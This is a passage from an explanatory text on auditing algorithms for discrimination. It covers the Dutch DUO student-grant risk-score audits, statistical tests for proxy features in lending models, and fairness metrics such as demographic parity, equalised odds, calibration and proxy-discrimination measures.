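DUO held no data on students' origins, so each audit had to work around the gap or wait for someone else to fill it.

The education ministry commissioned the first study, PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (March 2024). PwC counted students as a minority if they lived in a neighbourhood where many residents had a migration background. It then divided the majority's chance of selection by the minority's and treated anything below 80% as a sign of bias, a threshold borrowed from US agencies. PwC concluded that DUO had probably checked students in such neighbourhoods more often than their risk scores justified. This method misclassifies students of Dutch origin who live in these neighbourhoods and students with a migration background who live elsewhere. Such errors tend to make a gap between groups look smaller than it is.

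DUO hired Algorithm Audit, a Dutch foundation. For its first report, *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024), the foundation also had no data on origin, so it tested whether the three features predicted misuse. When DUO checked students at random, it found misuse in 3.6% of cases in 2014 and 3.8% in 2017, compared with 38.9% in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019 among students chosen by the usual process. In the random samples, the foundation found no reliable link between misuse and either age or education, but it did find one for some distance ranges.

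The two samples contained only 387 and 293 students, with about 14 and 11 cases of misuse respectively. That is too few to prove that age or education were useless, but the agency needed evidence that they worked and had none.

The report also found that distance from the parents' home counted twice, in the score and in the choice of whom to visit. Students who shared a postcode with their parents had an average score 3.7 times the overall average but were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a visit, probably because the instructions told staff to look for students living close to home. The foundation advised against using the same criterion in more than one step.

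In May 2024 Statistics Netherlands supplied the missing data by matching the records of more than 300,000 students to their countries of origin. It returned only totals, rounded to the nearest ten. Students counted as having a non-European background if they or a parent had been born outside Europe. With these totals, Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) could follow this group through each step of the 2014 process.

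| Students in 2014 | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|
| All recipients of the larger grant | 22.0% |
| Rated high or very high risk | 36.0% |
| Chosen by staff for a check | 63.2% |
| Checked and cleared | 45.5% |
| Checked and found to be misusing the grant | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk, and 6.2 times as likely to be chosen for a check. Students' education level and distance from their parents explain the bias in the score. The group made up 63.3% of students at the lowest vocational levels and 13.2% of university students, and its share fell from about 42% of those living within a kilometre of their parents to 11% of those more than 50 km away. Age partly offset these two effects, because students with a non-European background were older on average and the score gave older students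 fewer points.

An auditor who tested only the risk ratings in 2019 would have missed a disparity in who was checked. Students with a non-European background were rated high risk at 0.9 times the rate of Dutch-origin students. Many had been born abroad and their parents' addresses were missing, which put them in the "unknown" category. Staff still chose students with a non-European background for checks 3.6 times as often as Dutch-origin students.

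Algorithm Audit says that DUO's results can't be used to determine whether students with a non-European background misused grants more often. In 2014, DUO found misuse by about 60% of the students it checked from this group and by about one in six of the others. But staff had selected the two sets of students differently, the random samples were too small to settle the question, and the foundation couldn't examine whether the visits themselves were fair. DUO also lost about a quarter of the cases that students took to court, so its findings are an unreliable measure of misuse. The foundation found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and noted that instructions such as skipping student houses could have produced the bias.

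### The apology and repayments

On 1 March 2024 the Dutch education minister apologised for indirect discrimination, relying on PwC's report. In October a court annulled one of DUO's decisions because the agency had obtained its evidence through a discriminatory selection process. In November the Ministry of Education, Culture and Science announced in a letter, *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*, that it would reverse every fine and repayment demand from 2012 to June 2023, for about 10,000 students. The letter acknowledges that some students who had deliberately cheated would benefit too.

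The government set aside €61 million, with €47 million for the students and €14 million for administration, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Repayment of unjust DUO fines could take years*. In 2026 it accepted liability for further harm and added an €80 million scheme, which offers €2,000 each to the students DUO had penalised and €500 each to about 12,000 others whom inspectors had visited but who faced no financial consequences.

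The Dutch data protection authority reported in November 2024 that DUO had broken EU data protection law, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The authority found no objective justification for the three criteria and called the algorithm discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) criticises the authority for not fully testing each criterion against the legally protected grounds. Amnesty argues that the score also discriminated by socioeconomic position, because it gave vocational students more points. The audits did not need data on ethnicity to detect that effect, because type of education was one of the score's inputs.

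### Searching for clusters without labels

A tester with no group data can look for sets of similar people who do badly and then ask who they are. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) tried this on DUO's score in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*. Several of them work for Algorithm Audit and already knew the results from the official data, but they did not use those data in the search.

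Their method, *Hierarchical Bias-Aware Clustering*, works as follows:

1. Put all students in one cluster.
2. Pick the cluster whose members differ most in the outcome of interest, here whether the score rated them high risk.
3. Split it in two, so that students with similar education, age and distance end up together.
4. Keep the split if both parts are large enough.
5. Repeat with the clusters that remain until no further split is possible.

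Because the search looks for differences, it will find some by chance even in a fair system. The team therefore formed the clusters on 80% of the data, tested the differences on the other 20%, and used a stricter significance threshold because it was testing several clusters. In simulations, leaving out these steps produced false alarms.

They applied the method to the 214,599 students who had a risk score above zero in 2014. It returned three clusters.

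| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background | Typical members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students, mostly living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Mainly students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | More vocational students, living closer to their parents |

The last two columns of figures rise together, so the search led to the group the official data had identified. A rerun on 2019 data gave two clusters. In the first, 17% of people were rated high risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background. In the second, 46% were rated high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background.

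This is weaker evidence for the method than it looks, because the score was a formula based on education, age and distance, and the search grouped students by the same three features. It was almost bound to find clusters with different scores. Without the figures from Statistics Netherlands, an auditor would have learned only that vocational students living near their parents got high scores, which DUO already knew because it had written the rule. For the lender with two areas, a similar search would find in both Case 1 and Case 2 that applicants in North do worse than applicants in South.

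The method works better for deciding where to look. If an organisation learns that half of one cluster is rated high risk, it can ask a statistics office about that cluster or survey its members. The clusters also depend on the settings. An earlier run by Algorithm Audit, with a minimum of 25,000 students per cluster, produced clusters in which 3%, 21% and 53% of students were rated high risk, and the 53% cluster contained only students at the higher vocational levels.

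Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that clustering can't establish unlawful discrimination, because that requires a judgement about the law and the context. They had no data on any individual's origin, so they could only estimate each cluster's make-up from totals for each combination of education, age and distance. They also couldn't check whether most students' ratings were correct, because DUO had reviewed only 3,179 students by hand. The search covered only the score and left out the choices staff made by hand, where the gap grew most, and the 34,050 students in the "unknown" category, who included a disproportionate number born outside Europe.

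## Testing features for what they reveal about group membership

A lender that has group labels for some of its applicants, from a survey or matched records, can test its features directly. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how US lenders do this. Reviewers usually begin by reading through the features and asking whether each has an intuitive connection with repaying a loan, then look for features that correlate strongly with a protected attribute. Many lenders sort features into green (safe to use), yellow (needs more analysis) and red (not allowed in a model) lists. At many lenders, only a separate compliance team is allowed to see group data, so the person who built a feature may learn that it has to change without learning why.

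A fuller procedure has three steps:

1. Test each feature alone, both on average and value by value.
2. Test the features together by training a model to predict the protected attribute from all of them.
3. Check whether each feature still predicts the target among members of the same group.

### Correlation, mutual information and AUC

*Correlation* measures how closely two columns follow a straight line, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear link. In the two-area example, 16% of applicants are in group A and live in North. If group and area were unrelated, the share would be 0.2 × 0.4, or 8%. The correlation is the difference between these two shares, divided by a term that keeps the result between −1 and 1:

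(0.16 − 0.08) / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.41

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about someone's group. If a share *p* of people are in group A, the uncertainty in bits is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), which is 1 when the groups are equally likely and 0 when the group is certain. The uncertainty is 0.72 bits for all applicants, 0.97 bits in North, where the groups are closer to an even split, and 0.35 bits in South. Weighted by each area's share of applicants, the average uncertainty when the area is known is 0.4 × 0.97 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.60 bits. Knowing the area therefore reduces the uncertainty by 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12 bits.

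To compute the AUC, the lender ranks North above South and compares random pairs of one member of group A and one of group B. In 56% of the pairs (0.8 × 0.7), the member of A lives in North and the member of B in South. In another 38%, both live in the same area, and these ties count as half. The AUC is 0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75.

None of these calculations uses data on defaults, so the results are the same in Case 1, where default depends on group, and Case 2, where it depends on area. They are also the same for the postcode and its target-encoded version, because both divide people in the same way.

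It is harder to say whether such numbers are large. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) reports mutual information for the UCI Adult dataset, a table of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. The strongest candidate proxy for sex was a person's relationship to the head of the household, which scored 0.27. The figure uses natural logarithms, so no feature in this table could score above 0.64 for sex, and the relationship column removes over 40% of the uncertainty about a person's sex. The score looks modest because the paper describes the measure as running from 0 to 1.

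Even that average doesn't show how revealing some values are. All but one of the 19,716 husbands are men, and all but three of the 2,331 wives are women. Women make up 47% of people who live outside a family, so that value reveals little. Weerts and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the full table of counts as well as the summary measure.

### The most revealing value of a feature

A model can treat people differently because of a single feature value, such as "husband", even if the feature reveals little about most people. Sharma proposed a test for this in November 2026. Upstart, Sharma's employer, funded the work and has patent applications pending on some of the methods.

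The test finds the region of a feature where the group's share is highest. For a categorical feature, each value is a region. For a numeric feature such as income, the tester can sort people by income and divide them into ten equal bins. The feature counts as a proxy if the group's share in any region reaches a threshold *T*.

Using the same *T* for every group would make proxies for small groups much harder to detect. Bayes' rule shows why. If π is group A's share of all applicants, then

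P(A | region) / P(B | region) = [P(region | A) / P(region | B)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first bracket is the *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more common the region is among members of the group than among non-members. If *T* is 95%, a region needs a Bayes factor of 19 when the group is half the population, 614 when it is 3%, and 4.75 when it is 80%.

Sharma instead requires the same Bayes factor, *K*, for every group and calculates *T* from it. A region exactly at the threshold has odds of *T* / (1 − *T*), so

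*T* / (1 − *T*) = *K*π / (1 − π)

Multiplying out gives *T*(1 − π) = *K*π − *K*π*T*, and collecting the terms with *T* gives

*T* = *K*π / (1 − π + *K*π)

In the two-area example, 80% of group A and 30% of group B live in North, so the Bayes factor is 2.67. If the lender flags a feature only when the factor reaches 3, group A's share of North would have to reach 0.6 / 1.4, or 43%. Its share is 40%, so the area feature passes. A lender that refused everyone in North would still turn down 80% of group A and 30% of group B.

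The result changes if the lender also runs the test for group B. South is 3.5 times as common among members of B as among members of A. Group B makes up 93.3% of South, just above its threshold of 92.3%, so the feature now counts as a proxy. A lender should therefore test the comparison group as well, because a group's absence from an area can reveal as much about membership as its presence.

Sharma tried the method on artificial data with 10,000 records, of which 20% belonged to the group. The group's share of records rose steadily with the value of one feature. For another, the group's share was 83% in one tenth of the records, near the middle of the feature's range, and 13% elsewhere. A third had a rare value found in 1% of records, 83% of them from the group. All three features had a true Bayes factor of 19 in their most revealing region.

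| Feature | Highest group share found | AUC | Correlation | Mutual information (natural logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth link | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.204 |
| Local pocket | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.098 |
| Rare value | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.009 |

AUC and correlation almost completely missed the local pocket. AUC stayed at 0.52 even when Sharma raised the Bayes factor to 100. Mutual information detected the pocket but was close to zero for the rare value. The highest share averaged slightly below the threshold of 0.826 for all three features, so the test would often miss a proxy that barely meets the standard.

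The comparison somewhat understates what AUC can detect. For numeric features, Sharma ranked people by the raw value, which can't single out a pocket of values in the middle of the range. A decision tree that predicted group membership from the same feature would find the pocket and reach an AUC of about 0.70. No such change helps much with the rare value, because only 4% of the group has it.

On the Adult data, again with a required factor of 19, the test picked out "husband" for men, and "wife" and private household service for women. Women made up 94% of the 242 people in that occupation. For race, the test picked out only countries of origin, including Jamaica and Haiti for Black people and nine places for Asian and Pacific Islander people. No value counted as a proxy for being white, because white people make up 85.5% of the table, which raises their threshold to 99.1%.

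US origin is informative about whether someone is Asian or Pacific Islander, because it applies to 43,832 people and lowers the chance of being in that group from 3.1% to 1.0%. Sharma notes that it had higher mutual information with being in the group than coming from China, India or Vietnam did, and treats this as a weakness of the measure. But mutual information counts many small clues like this one, while the highest-share test picks out a few strong ones.

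### Features in combination

Sharma acknowledges that several features can each pass individually and still reveal group membership together. The second step of the procedure, the joint test, is meant to catch this. Its result is the model's AUC on people who were not in the training data.

The test's result depends on the type of model used. In the earlier example with two yes/no questions, where group membership is related only to whether the answers agree, a logistic regression on the two answers gets an AUC of 0.5, while a decision tree gets 0.9. Weerts and colleagues recommend using the same type of model for the test as for the actual decisions, so that the test can find any relationships the decision model could use. Their example is a former boys' school that now admits girls. The school and the year of graduation may each reveal little about sex, but together they identify the graduates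 who must be men.

Ceccon and colleagues ran the joint test on datasets common in fairness research. They also measured how much harm strong proxies do when the recorded outcomes are biased. To create this bias, they changed every favourable outcome in the disadvantaged group's training data to unfavourable. They then trained a logistic regression without the protected attribute and tested it on unaltered data. The gap below is the difference between the groups in the share of people with a truly favourable outcome whom the model classified correctly.

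| Dataset and protected attribute | AUC of the joint test | Gap with the original records | Gap with the altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census income, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Communities and crimes, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| US census income, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| COMPAS, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| US census employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

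The gap grew most where the other columns revealed the attribute well. Strong proxies let the model learn that a particular group gets bad outcomes, whereas with weak ones the false records lower its predictions for both groups. Even changing a fifth of the favourable outcomes, rather than all of them, widened the gap between men and women in the income data from 0.08 to 0.21. When the researchers removed the columns most correlated with sex one at a time, the biased records did less damage.

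The joint test doesn't identify which feature to change. With the two yes/no questions, for example, removing either answer lowers the AUC from 0.9 to 0.5. Someone who has just built a feature can run the test with and without it. If the AUC barely changes, the other columns already contain most of the feature's information about group membership, though the feature may still make that information easier for a simple model to use.

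### Proxies inside a regression model

A joint test shows what a set of features could reveal about group membership, but the decision model may not use them that way. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) presents a way to search for proxies within a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

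They look for *components*, which are sums that include anywhere from none to all of each feature's weighted contribution. Part of a contribution can be a better proxy than the whole. Suppose *X*₁ is a random number plus 1 for members of group A, and *X*₂ is the same random number without the addition. A model that scores people by *X*₁ − 2*X*₂ contains the component *X*₁ − *X*₂, which includes all of the first contribution and half of the second. That component is 1 for group A and 0 for group B.

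A component is a proxy if its association and influence both pass set thresholds. Its *association* is its squared correlation with the protected attribute, and its *influence* is its variance divided by the variance of the model's output. The search finds the most influential component among those with enough association. The exact search problem can be hard to solve, so Yeom and colleagues also give an approximate version, which never misses a proxy but can flag components that aren't proxies. Their searches took less than a second.

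They tried the method on two models. One approximated the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. Among components whose association with race was at least 0.05, the most influential one they found had an influence below 0.01, so any proxy for race was weak. Much of that component's association with race came from one input, gang membership.

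The other model predicted violent crime rates in 1,994 US communities from 90 inputs, none of which measured race directly. One component of the model combined 58 inputs and had an association of 0.85 with the community's racial make-up and an influence of 0.34. The highest association for any single input was 0.73. Testing the inputs one by one would therefore have found strong proxies but underestimated how strong a proxy the model contained.

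One component of the same model had an influence of 14.5, meaning it varied 14.5 times as much as the model's output. This can happen because other terms cancel most of the component's variation. Yeom and colleagues count such a component as a proxy, but it is debatable whether a model uses group information that is mostly canceled before the final score.

The method works only for linear regression. In a model made of many decision trees, a feature's effect depends on the values of the others, so there is no fixed list of contributions to search.

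### Prediction within groups

The lender needs Prince and Schwarcz's test to tell Case 1 from Case 2. Here, that means comparing default rates between areas within each group.

| North's default rate minus South's (percentage points) | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 3.3 | 6 |
| Group A only | 0 | 6 |
| Group B only | 0 | 6 |

The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) applies the same idea to whole scoring models. A feature has a "differential effect" if its weight differs from the weight it would get in a "demographically neutral environment". A modeller can create this environment by adding the protected attribute as a control, or by estimating the weights within a single group. In a model that predicts default from area, the weight on area would fall to zero in Case 1 and stay the same in Case 2. In US credit records, the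 average age of a person's accounts seems to predict repayment partly because it reflects their own age. It also appears to count against recent immigrants, whose credit histories can make them look younger than they are.

The comparison needs many people in every combination of group and area. Only 400 members of group A live in South, so in Case 1 chance alone could easily produce a 4-point difference between the areas within group A, although the true difference is zero. An error of that size is small enough that the lender can still tell Case 1 from Case 2. With 1,000 applicants in total and 40 members of group A in South, chance could produce a 14-point difference, so the lender would learn little from group A alone. Combining the groups helps if the area has the same effect on default in both.

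A lender has to repeat this check for each model because it depends on the target, but has to run the tests of proxy capacity only once for each population.

### Cut-offs, chance and small groups

No US regulator has set a cut-off for any of these tests. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that there are "still no metrics or no concrete, crispy, guidance". An engineer said that there is no right or wrong answer as long as the testing is reasonable. Another said that firms mostly test for disparities by race and sex because that seems to satisfy regulators, although the law covers other attributes.

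The cut-off can decide the outcome. In the two-area example, the area feature passes Sharma's test for both groups if the required Bayes factor is 19, but fails for group B if it is 3. Sharma used 19 for the Adult data and 3 in another experiment, where low educational attainment only just counted as a proxy for belonging to a small racial category, with a factor of 3.2. Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either of their thresholds much above 0.05. The area feature's squared correlation with group is 0.17, so by their standard a linear model that used only the area would contain a proxy.

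Sharma suggests calculating the Bayes factors of features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, and setting the cut-off with those in mind. A lender can also use two cut-offs to sort features into low, medium and high risk. Basing cut-offs on accepted features would make decisions more consistent, but if one of those features is itself a strong proxy, the cut-off will let through others like it.

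Testing many features produces false alarms. Suppose a lender has survey replies from 300 applicants, 20% of them in group A, and tests 200 features that are unrelated to group membership. Splitting each feature into ten bins of 30 people gives 2,000 bins. By chance, about six of them will contain 13 or more members of group A, enough to reach the 43% threshold.

Sharma's remedy is to replace each share with a cautious estimate, the lower end of a statistical interval. In the Adult data, 25 of the 30 people from Hong Kong were Asian or Pacific Islander, a share of 83%, but the cautious estimate was 70%. In the survey example, a bin of 30 would need 18 members of group A before it counted. This rules out nearly all the false alarms but misses some real proxies. The method also ignores regions with fewer than 30 people, so it leaves out Laos, although all 23 people from there were Asian or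 Pacific Islander. If the group labels are estimates, the lender also has to lower the threshold, because errors in the labels usually pull the measured share towards the average.

The cautious estimate applies to each region separately and doesn't correct for the number of regions. As Weerts and colleagues point out, the number of tests grows quickly once a tester also considers combinations of features and subgroups of each protected group. A simple safeguard is to search for proxies in half of the data and confirm them in the other half, though small groups may not have enough members for this.

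When a group is small, a feature can also count as a proxy for it even if most people with that feature are outside the group. The category "other race" makes up 0.8% of the Adult data, so with a required factor of 19 its threshold is only 14%. Coming from the Dominican Republic counts as a proxy for this category, although 80% of the people from there are in other racial categories. It is strong evidence of belonging to the category, but a model that penalised it would mostly affect people outside the category.

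### Upstart's proxy review

Upstart, which lends through partner banks, used information about applicants' education in its model. In 2020 two advocacy groups, including the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, raised concerns that this could disadvantage communities of color. Upstart and the two groups agreed to appoint the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) found that the input variables did not individually appear to be meaningful predictors of race or national origin. The monitor could not assess whether the machine-learning model combined them in ways that acted as proxies. It suggested that Upstart keep weighing this risk, and the feasibility of a more interpretable model, against the benefits of its existing model.

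At the end of the Upstart monitorship, Relman Colfax (2024) reported no quantitative evidence that any variable was a close proxy for a protected attribute. But it found that Upstart's model produced approval disparities for Black applicants, and it identified an alternative model that would probably have been viable and reduced the disparities.

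## Fairness metrics for the model's decisions

A model can produce approval disparities even when reviewers find no close proxy among its features, as happened at Upstart, so a lender has to measure the model's decisions as well as its features. Most metrics for this compare a rate between groups, and they differ in which people they count.

Suppose the lender with two areas scores each applicant by the past default rate of their area and refuses anyone whose score exceeds 12%. North's rate is 14% in both cases. South's is 10.7% in Case 1, where default depends on group, and 8% in Case 2, where it depends on area. In both cases, the lender therefore refuses everyone in North and approves everyone in South.

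| | Case 1: A | Case 1: B | Case 2: A | Case 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of all applicants | 20% | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| Approved, out of those who would repay | 20% | 70% | 21% | 71% |
| Approved, out of those who would default | 20% | 70% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Defaults, out of those approved | 20% | 10% | 8% | 8% |
| Defaults there would have been among those refused | 20% | 10% | 14% | 14% |

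### Approval rates and the four-fifths rule

*Demographic parity* holds when every group has the same approval rate:

P(approved | A) = P(approved | B)

The lender approves 400 of the 2,000 members of group A (20%) and 5,600 of the 8,000 members of group B (70%), a gap of 50 percentage points. The gap is the same in both cases because it depends only on where people live and which area the lender refuses.

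In the United States, people usually express such a gap as the *adverse impact ratio*, the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the comparison group. Here it is 20% / 70%, or 0.29. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. The rule became federal policy in 1978, when the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. It covers hiring and promotion, but lenders apply it by analogy.

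Its official standing is now in doubt. In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the EEOC that the Guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main federal statute on employment discrimination. The government's personnel office then removed references to them from federal hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, which describes the effect on private employers as limited. The EEOC plans to rescind its own version. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but the agency had not issued one when the National Law Review described the plan.

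The opinion doesn't bind courts, and Title VII still provides for disparate-impact claims. The law firm Ogletree points out that adverse-impact analysis is a statistical method, not a legal theory, and that plaintiffs can also use data to help prove intentional discrimination.

The ratio compares approval rates, so it can be close to 1 even when one group is refused much more often than the other. A lender that approves 96% of group A and 98% of group B has a ratio of 0.98, although it refuses members of A twice as often. With few applicants, one decision can also move the ratio across the threshold. If a lender approves 7 of 10 people in one group and 90 of 100 in the other, the ratio is 0.78, and one more approval in the first group would raise it to 0.89.

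### Error rates

Demographic parity ignores whether applicants would repay. *Equalised odds* takes this into account by comparing people with the same outcome:

P(approved | would repay, A) = P(approved | would repay, B)

P(approved | would default, A) = P(approved | would default, B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced this criterion, along with a weaker one called *equal opportunity* that requires only the first line.

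In Case 1, 320 of the 1,600 members of group A who would repay live in South and get loans, which is 20%. For group B the figure is 5,040 of 7,200, or 70%. In Case 2 the figures are 368 of 1,744 (21%) for group A and 5,152 of 7,216 (71%) for group B. So equal opportunity fails by about 50 percentage points whether the postcode stands in for group or measures a real difference in risk between areas.

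A lender can't calculate these rates from its current loans, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It needs records from a time when it lent in North, figures from another lender, or a model's predictions.

### Calibration within groups

A score has *calibration within groups* if, among people given the same score, the predicted outcome occurs equally often in every group:

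P(default | score = *s*, A) = P(default | score = *s*, B) for every score *s*

In Case 1, among people who score 14%, 20% of group A and 10% of group B default. The groups differ in the same way among people who score 10.7%. In Case 2, in both groups, 14% of people who score 14% default, and 8% of people who score 8% default. Of these criteria, only calibration fails in Case 1 and holds in Case 2.

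The lender can check part of this from its own loans, since it sees who defaults among the people it approves. In Case 1, 20% of those approved in group A and 10% in group B default, and in Case 2, 8% in each group do. But comparing everyone above or below a cutoff can mislead when their scores vary, so the lender has to compare people with the same score. If the lender in Case 2 raised its cutoff to 15%, it would approve everyone, and 12.8% of group A and 9.8% of group B would default, even though the score is perfectly calibrated.

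It is also easy to build a calibrated score that leaves out useful information. Suppose that in Case 2, half the people in each group in North have repaid an earlier loan and default 4% of the time, while the other half default 24% of the time. The average in North is still 14%, so the area score stays calibrated. Yet the lender refuses 2,000 people who are safer than the people it approves in South. A lender that wanted to keep out group A could deliberately ignore repayment records and still meet the calibration criterion.

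### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

No score can satisfy every criterion at once unless the groups have the same default rate or the score predicts perfectly. The best-known proof is in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2017). A short version of the proof uses full calibration, which means that in each group, a share *s* of the people with score *s* default.

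Take one group with default rate *p*. Let *r* be the average score of its members who would repay and *d* the average score of those who would default. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to *p*. That average is also a weighted average of *r* and *d*:

*p* = (1 − *p*) × *r* + *p* × *d*

Solving for *r* gives

*r* = (1 − *d*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

Now suppose the two groups have equal error rates at every cutoff. Then the scores of people who would repay follow the same distribution in both groups, and so do the scores of people who would default, so *r* and *d* are the same in both groups. But *p* / (1 − *p*) differs because the groups have different default rates, so the equation can hold for both only if 1 − *d* is zero. Then *d* is 1 and *r* is 0, which means everyone who would default scores 100% and everyone who would repay scores 0%.

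Case 2 shows the conflict. The score is calibrated, and 12.8% of group A and 9.8% of group B default. Among people who would repay, the average score is 12.7% in group A and 9.7% in group B. With a 12% cutoff, the lender refuses 79% of these people in group A and 29% in group B.

A single cutoff can give two groups equal error rates, but its refusals may then be less accurate for one group than for the other. Suppose 20% of group A and 10% of group B default, and the lender refuses half of the defaulters and a tenth of the repayers in each group. Then 56% of the people it refuses in group A would have defaulted, but only 36% of those in group B. Members of B could fairly object that the lender refuses them on weaker evidence.

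Hinsch's argument for equal predictive value supports calibration. The argument is strong when the score uses everything the lender could reasonably find out, because an applicant's risk then determines the outcome. It is much weaker when a lender scores people by area alone, since better information about individuals might reduce the difference in errors between groups while keeping the score calibrated.

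### The group-averaged score

Calibration within groups fails in Case 1, but the failure doesn't directly give the score an applicant would have had without the proxy. Four actuarial researchers, Mathias Lindholm, Ronald Richman, Andreas Tsanakas and Mario Wüthrich, proposed such a benchmark for insurance, which they call the discrimination-free price. It requires a model that knows each person's group. For features *x*, the *group-averaged score* is

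P(A) × P(default | *x*, A) + P(B) × P(default | *x*, B)

A model without the group column averages the same two risks, one for each group, but weights them by P(A | *x*) and P(B | *x*). Features that act as proxies for group membership therefore affect the score by changing these weights. The group-averaged score uses fixed weights, which removes this effect.

| | Case 1: North | Case 1: South | Case 2: North | Case 2: South |
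|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 14% | 10.7% | 14% | 8% |
| Group-averaged score | 12% | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Departure (percentage points) | +2 | −1.3 | 0 | 0 |

In Case 1 both areas get 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%. The actual scores differ from 12% because North has a larger share of group A. In Case 2 the two groups have equal risk within each area, so the weights make no difference.

The benchmark is not designed to produce demographic parity. In Case 2, a lender using it would still refuse 80% of group A and 30% of group B.

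Group averaging can also get the total number of defaults wrong. In a variant of the example, 20% of group A and 10% of group B default in North, but 8% of each group defaults in South. North's actual rate is again 14%, and the group-averaged scores are 12% in North and 8% in South. These scores predict 960 defaults among the 10,000 applicants, but 1,040 people would default. For an insurer, such an error means that premiums don't cover claims. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) calls the population shares the most natural weights but notes that one can choose others, for instance to make the total correct.

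### One number for proxy discrimination

A regulator or a company with thousands of different scores may want one figure for how far they depart from scores without proxy effects. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, proposed a measure for this. They first define the set of scores that count as free of proxy discrimination:

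*c* + *v*₁ × P(default | *x*, A) + *v*₂ × P(default | *x*, B)

The constant *c* and the weights *v*₁ and *v*₂ must be the same for every applicant. The weights can't be negative or add up to more than 1. They may add up to less because a lender isn't using proxies if it gives everyone the same score, or if it mixes that score with the group-averaged one.

The measure, PD, finds the member of this set closest to the actual score and compares the remaining difference with the variation in the score:

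PD = smallest average of (actual score − permitted score)² / variance of the actual score

PD ranges from 0 to 1. In Case 1, the risks are 20% and 10% in both areas, so every permitted score is the same for everyone. None of the variation in the actual score is permitted, so PD is 1. In Case 2, the actual score is permitted, so PD is 0.

A PD that looks small can describe a substantial proxy effect, because PD squares differences. In the intermediate example, where every default rate is halfway between its values in the two cases, the areas differ by 4.7 points overall but by only 3 within each group, so a permitted score can have a gap of at most 3 points. The remaining 1.7 points are 36% of the 4.7-point gap, but PD is 0.36², or 0.13.

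Lindholm and colleagues also measure demographic unfairness, UF, as the variance of the groups' average scores divided by the variance of all scores. With two areas, UF depends only on how group A is spread across them, so it is 0.17 in Case 1, in Case 2 and halfway between the two cases. The two metrics measure different things, so a lender can score badly on one and perfectly on the other.

PD has some odd properties:

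- It can miss a proxy. In the variant where only North has a difference between groups, weights of 0.4 and 0.6 reproduce the actual scores of 14% and 8% exactly, so PD is 0. Yet those weights are simply North's population shares, and members of group B there get a score 4 points above their own risk. With more areas of differing composition, one set of weights would no longer fit them all, and PD would rise above 0.
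- It ignores proxy effects that make a feature matter less. If the riskier group lives mostly in the safer area, the two effects partly cancel, and a permitted score with smaller weights can match the result.
- It penalises plain mark-ups. If the lender in Case 2 multiplied every score by 1.5, PD would rise from 0 to 0.11.

Lindholm and colleagues discuss the last point and call the penalty excessive. They suggest splitting a commercial price into a risk prediction and a mark-up and applying PD only to the prediction. They also warn against using the closest permitted score as a replacement price, since its weights depend on how features and groups are related in one company's data. A stricter definition in their earlier work requires that a company's pricing method not depend on that relationship at all, which would rule out the score in the variant.

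Estimating PD requires group labels and a model of risk for each group, and the estimate depends on the type of model. The 2024 paper suggests computing PD against several plausible models. For location features, estimating the group labels from addresses would make the test circular, a problem that also undermines other tests.

In the published version, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to real motor insurance data with ethnicity as the protected attribute. They found substantial proxy effects for one ethnic group, with younger drivers among the most heavily affected. They also measured the effect on each policyholder as the actual price minus the closest permitted one. In Case 1 this is +2 points for everyone in North and −1.3 for everyone in South. The members of group B in North therefore pay more because of their neighbours' risk.

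### Splitting the effect of one feature

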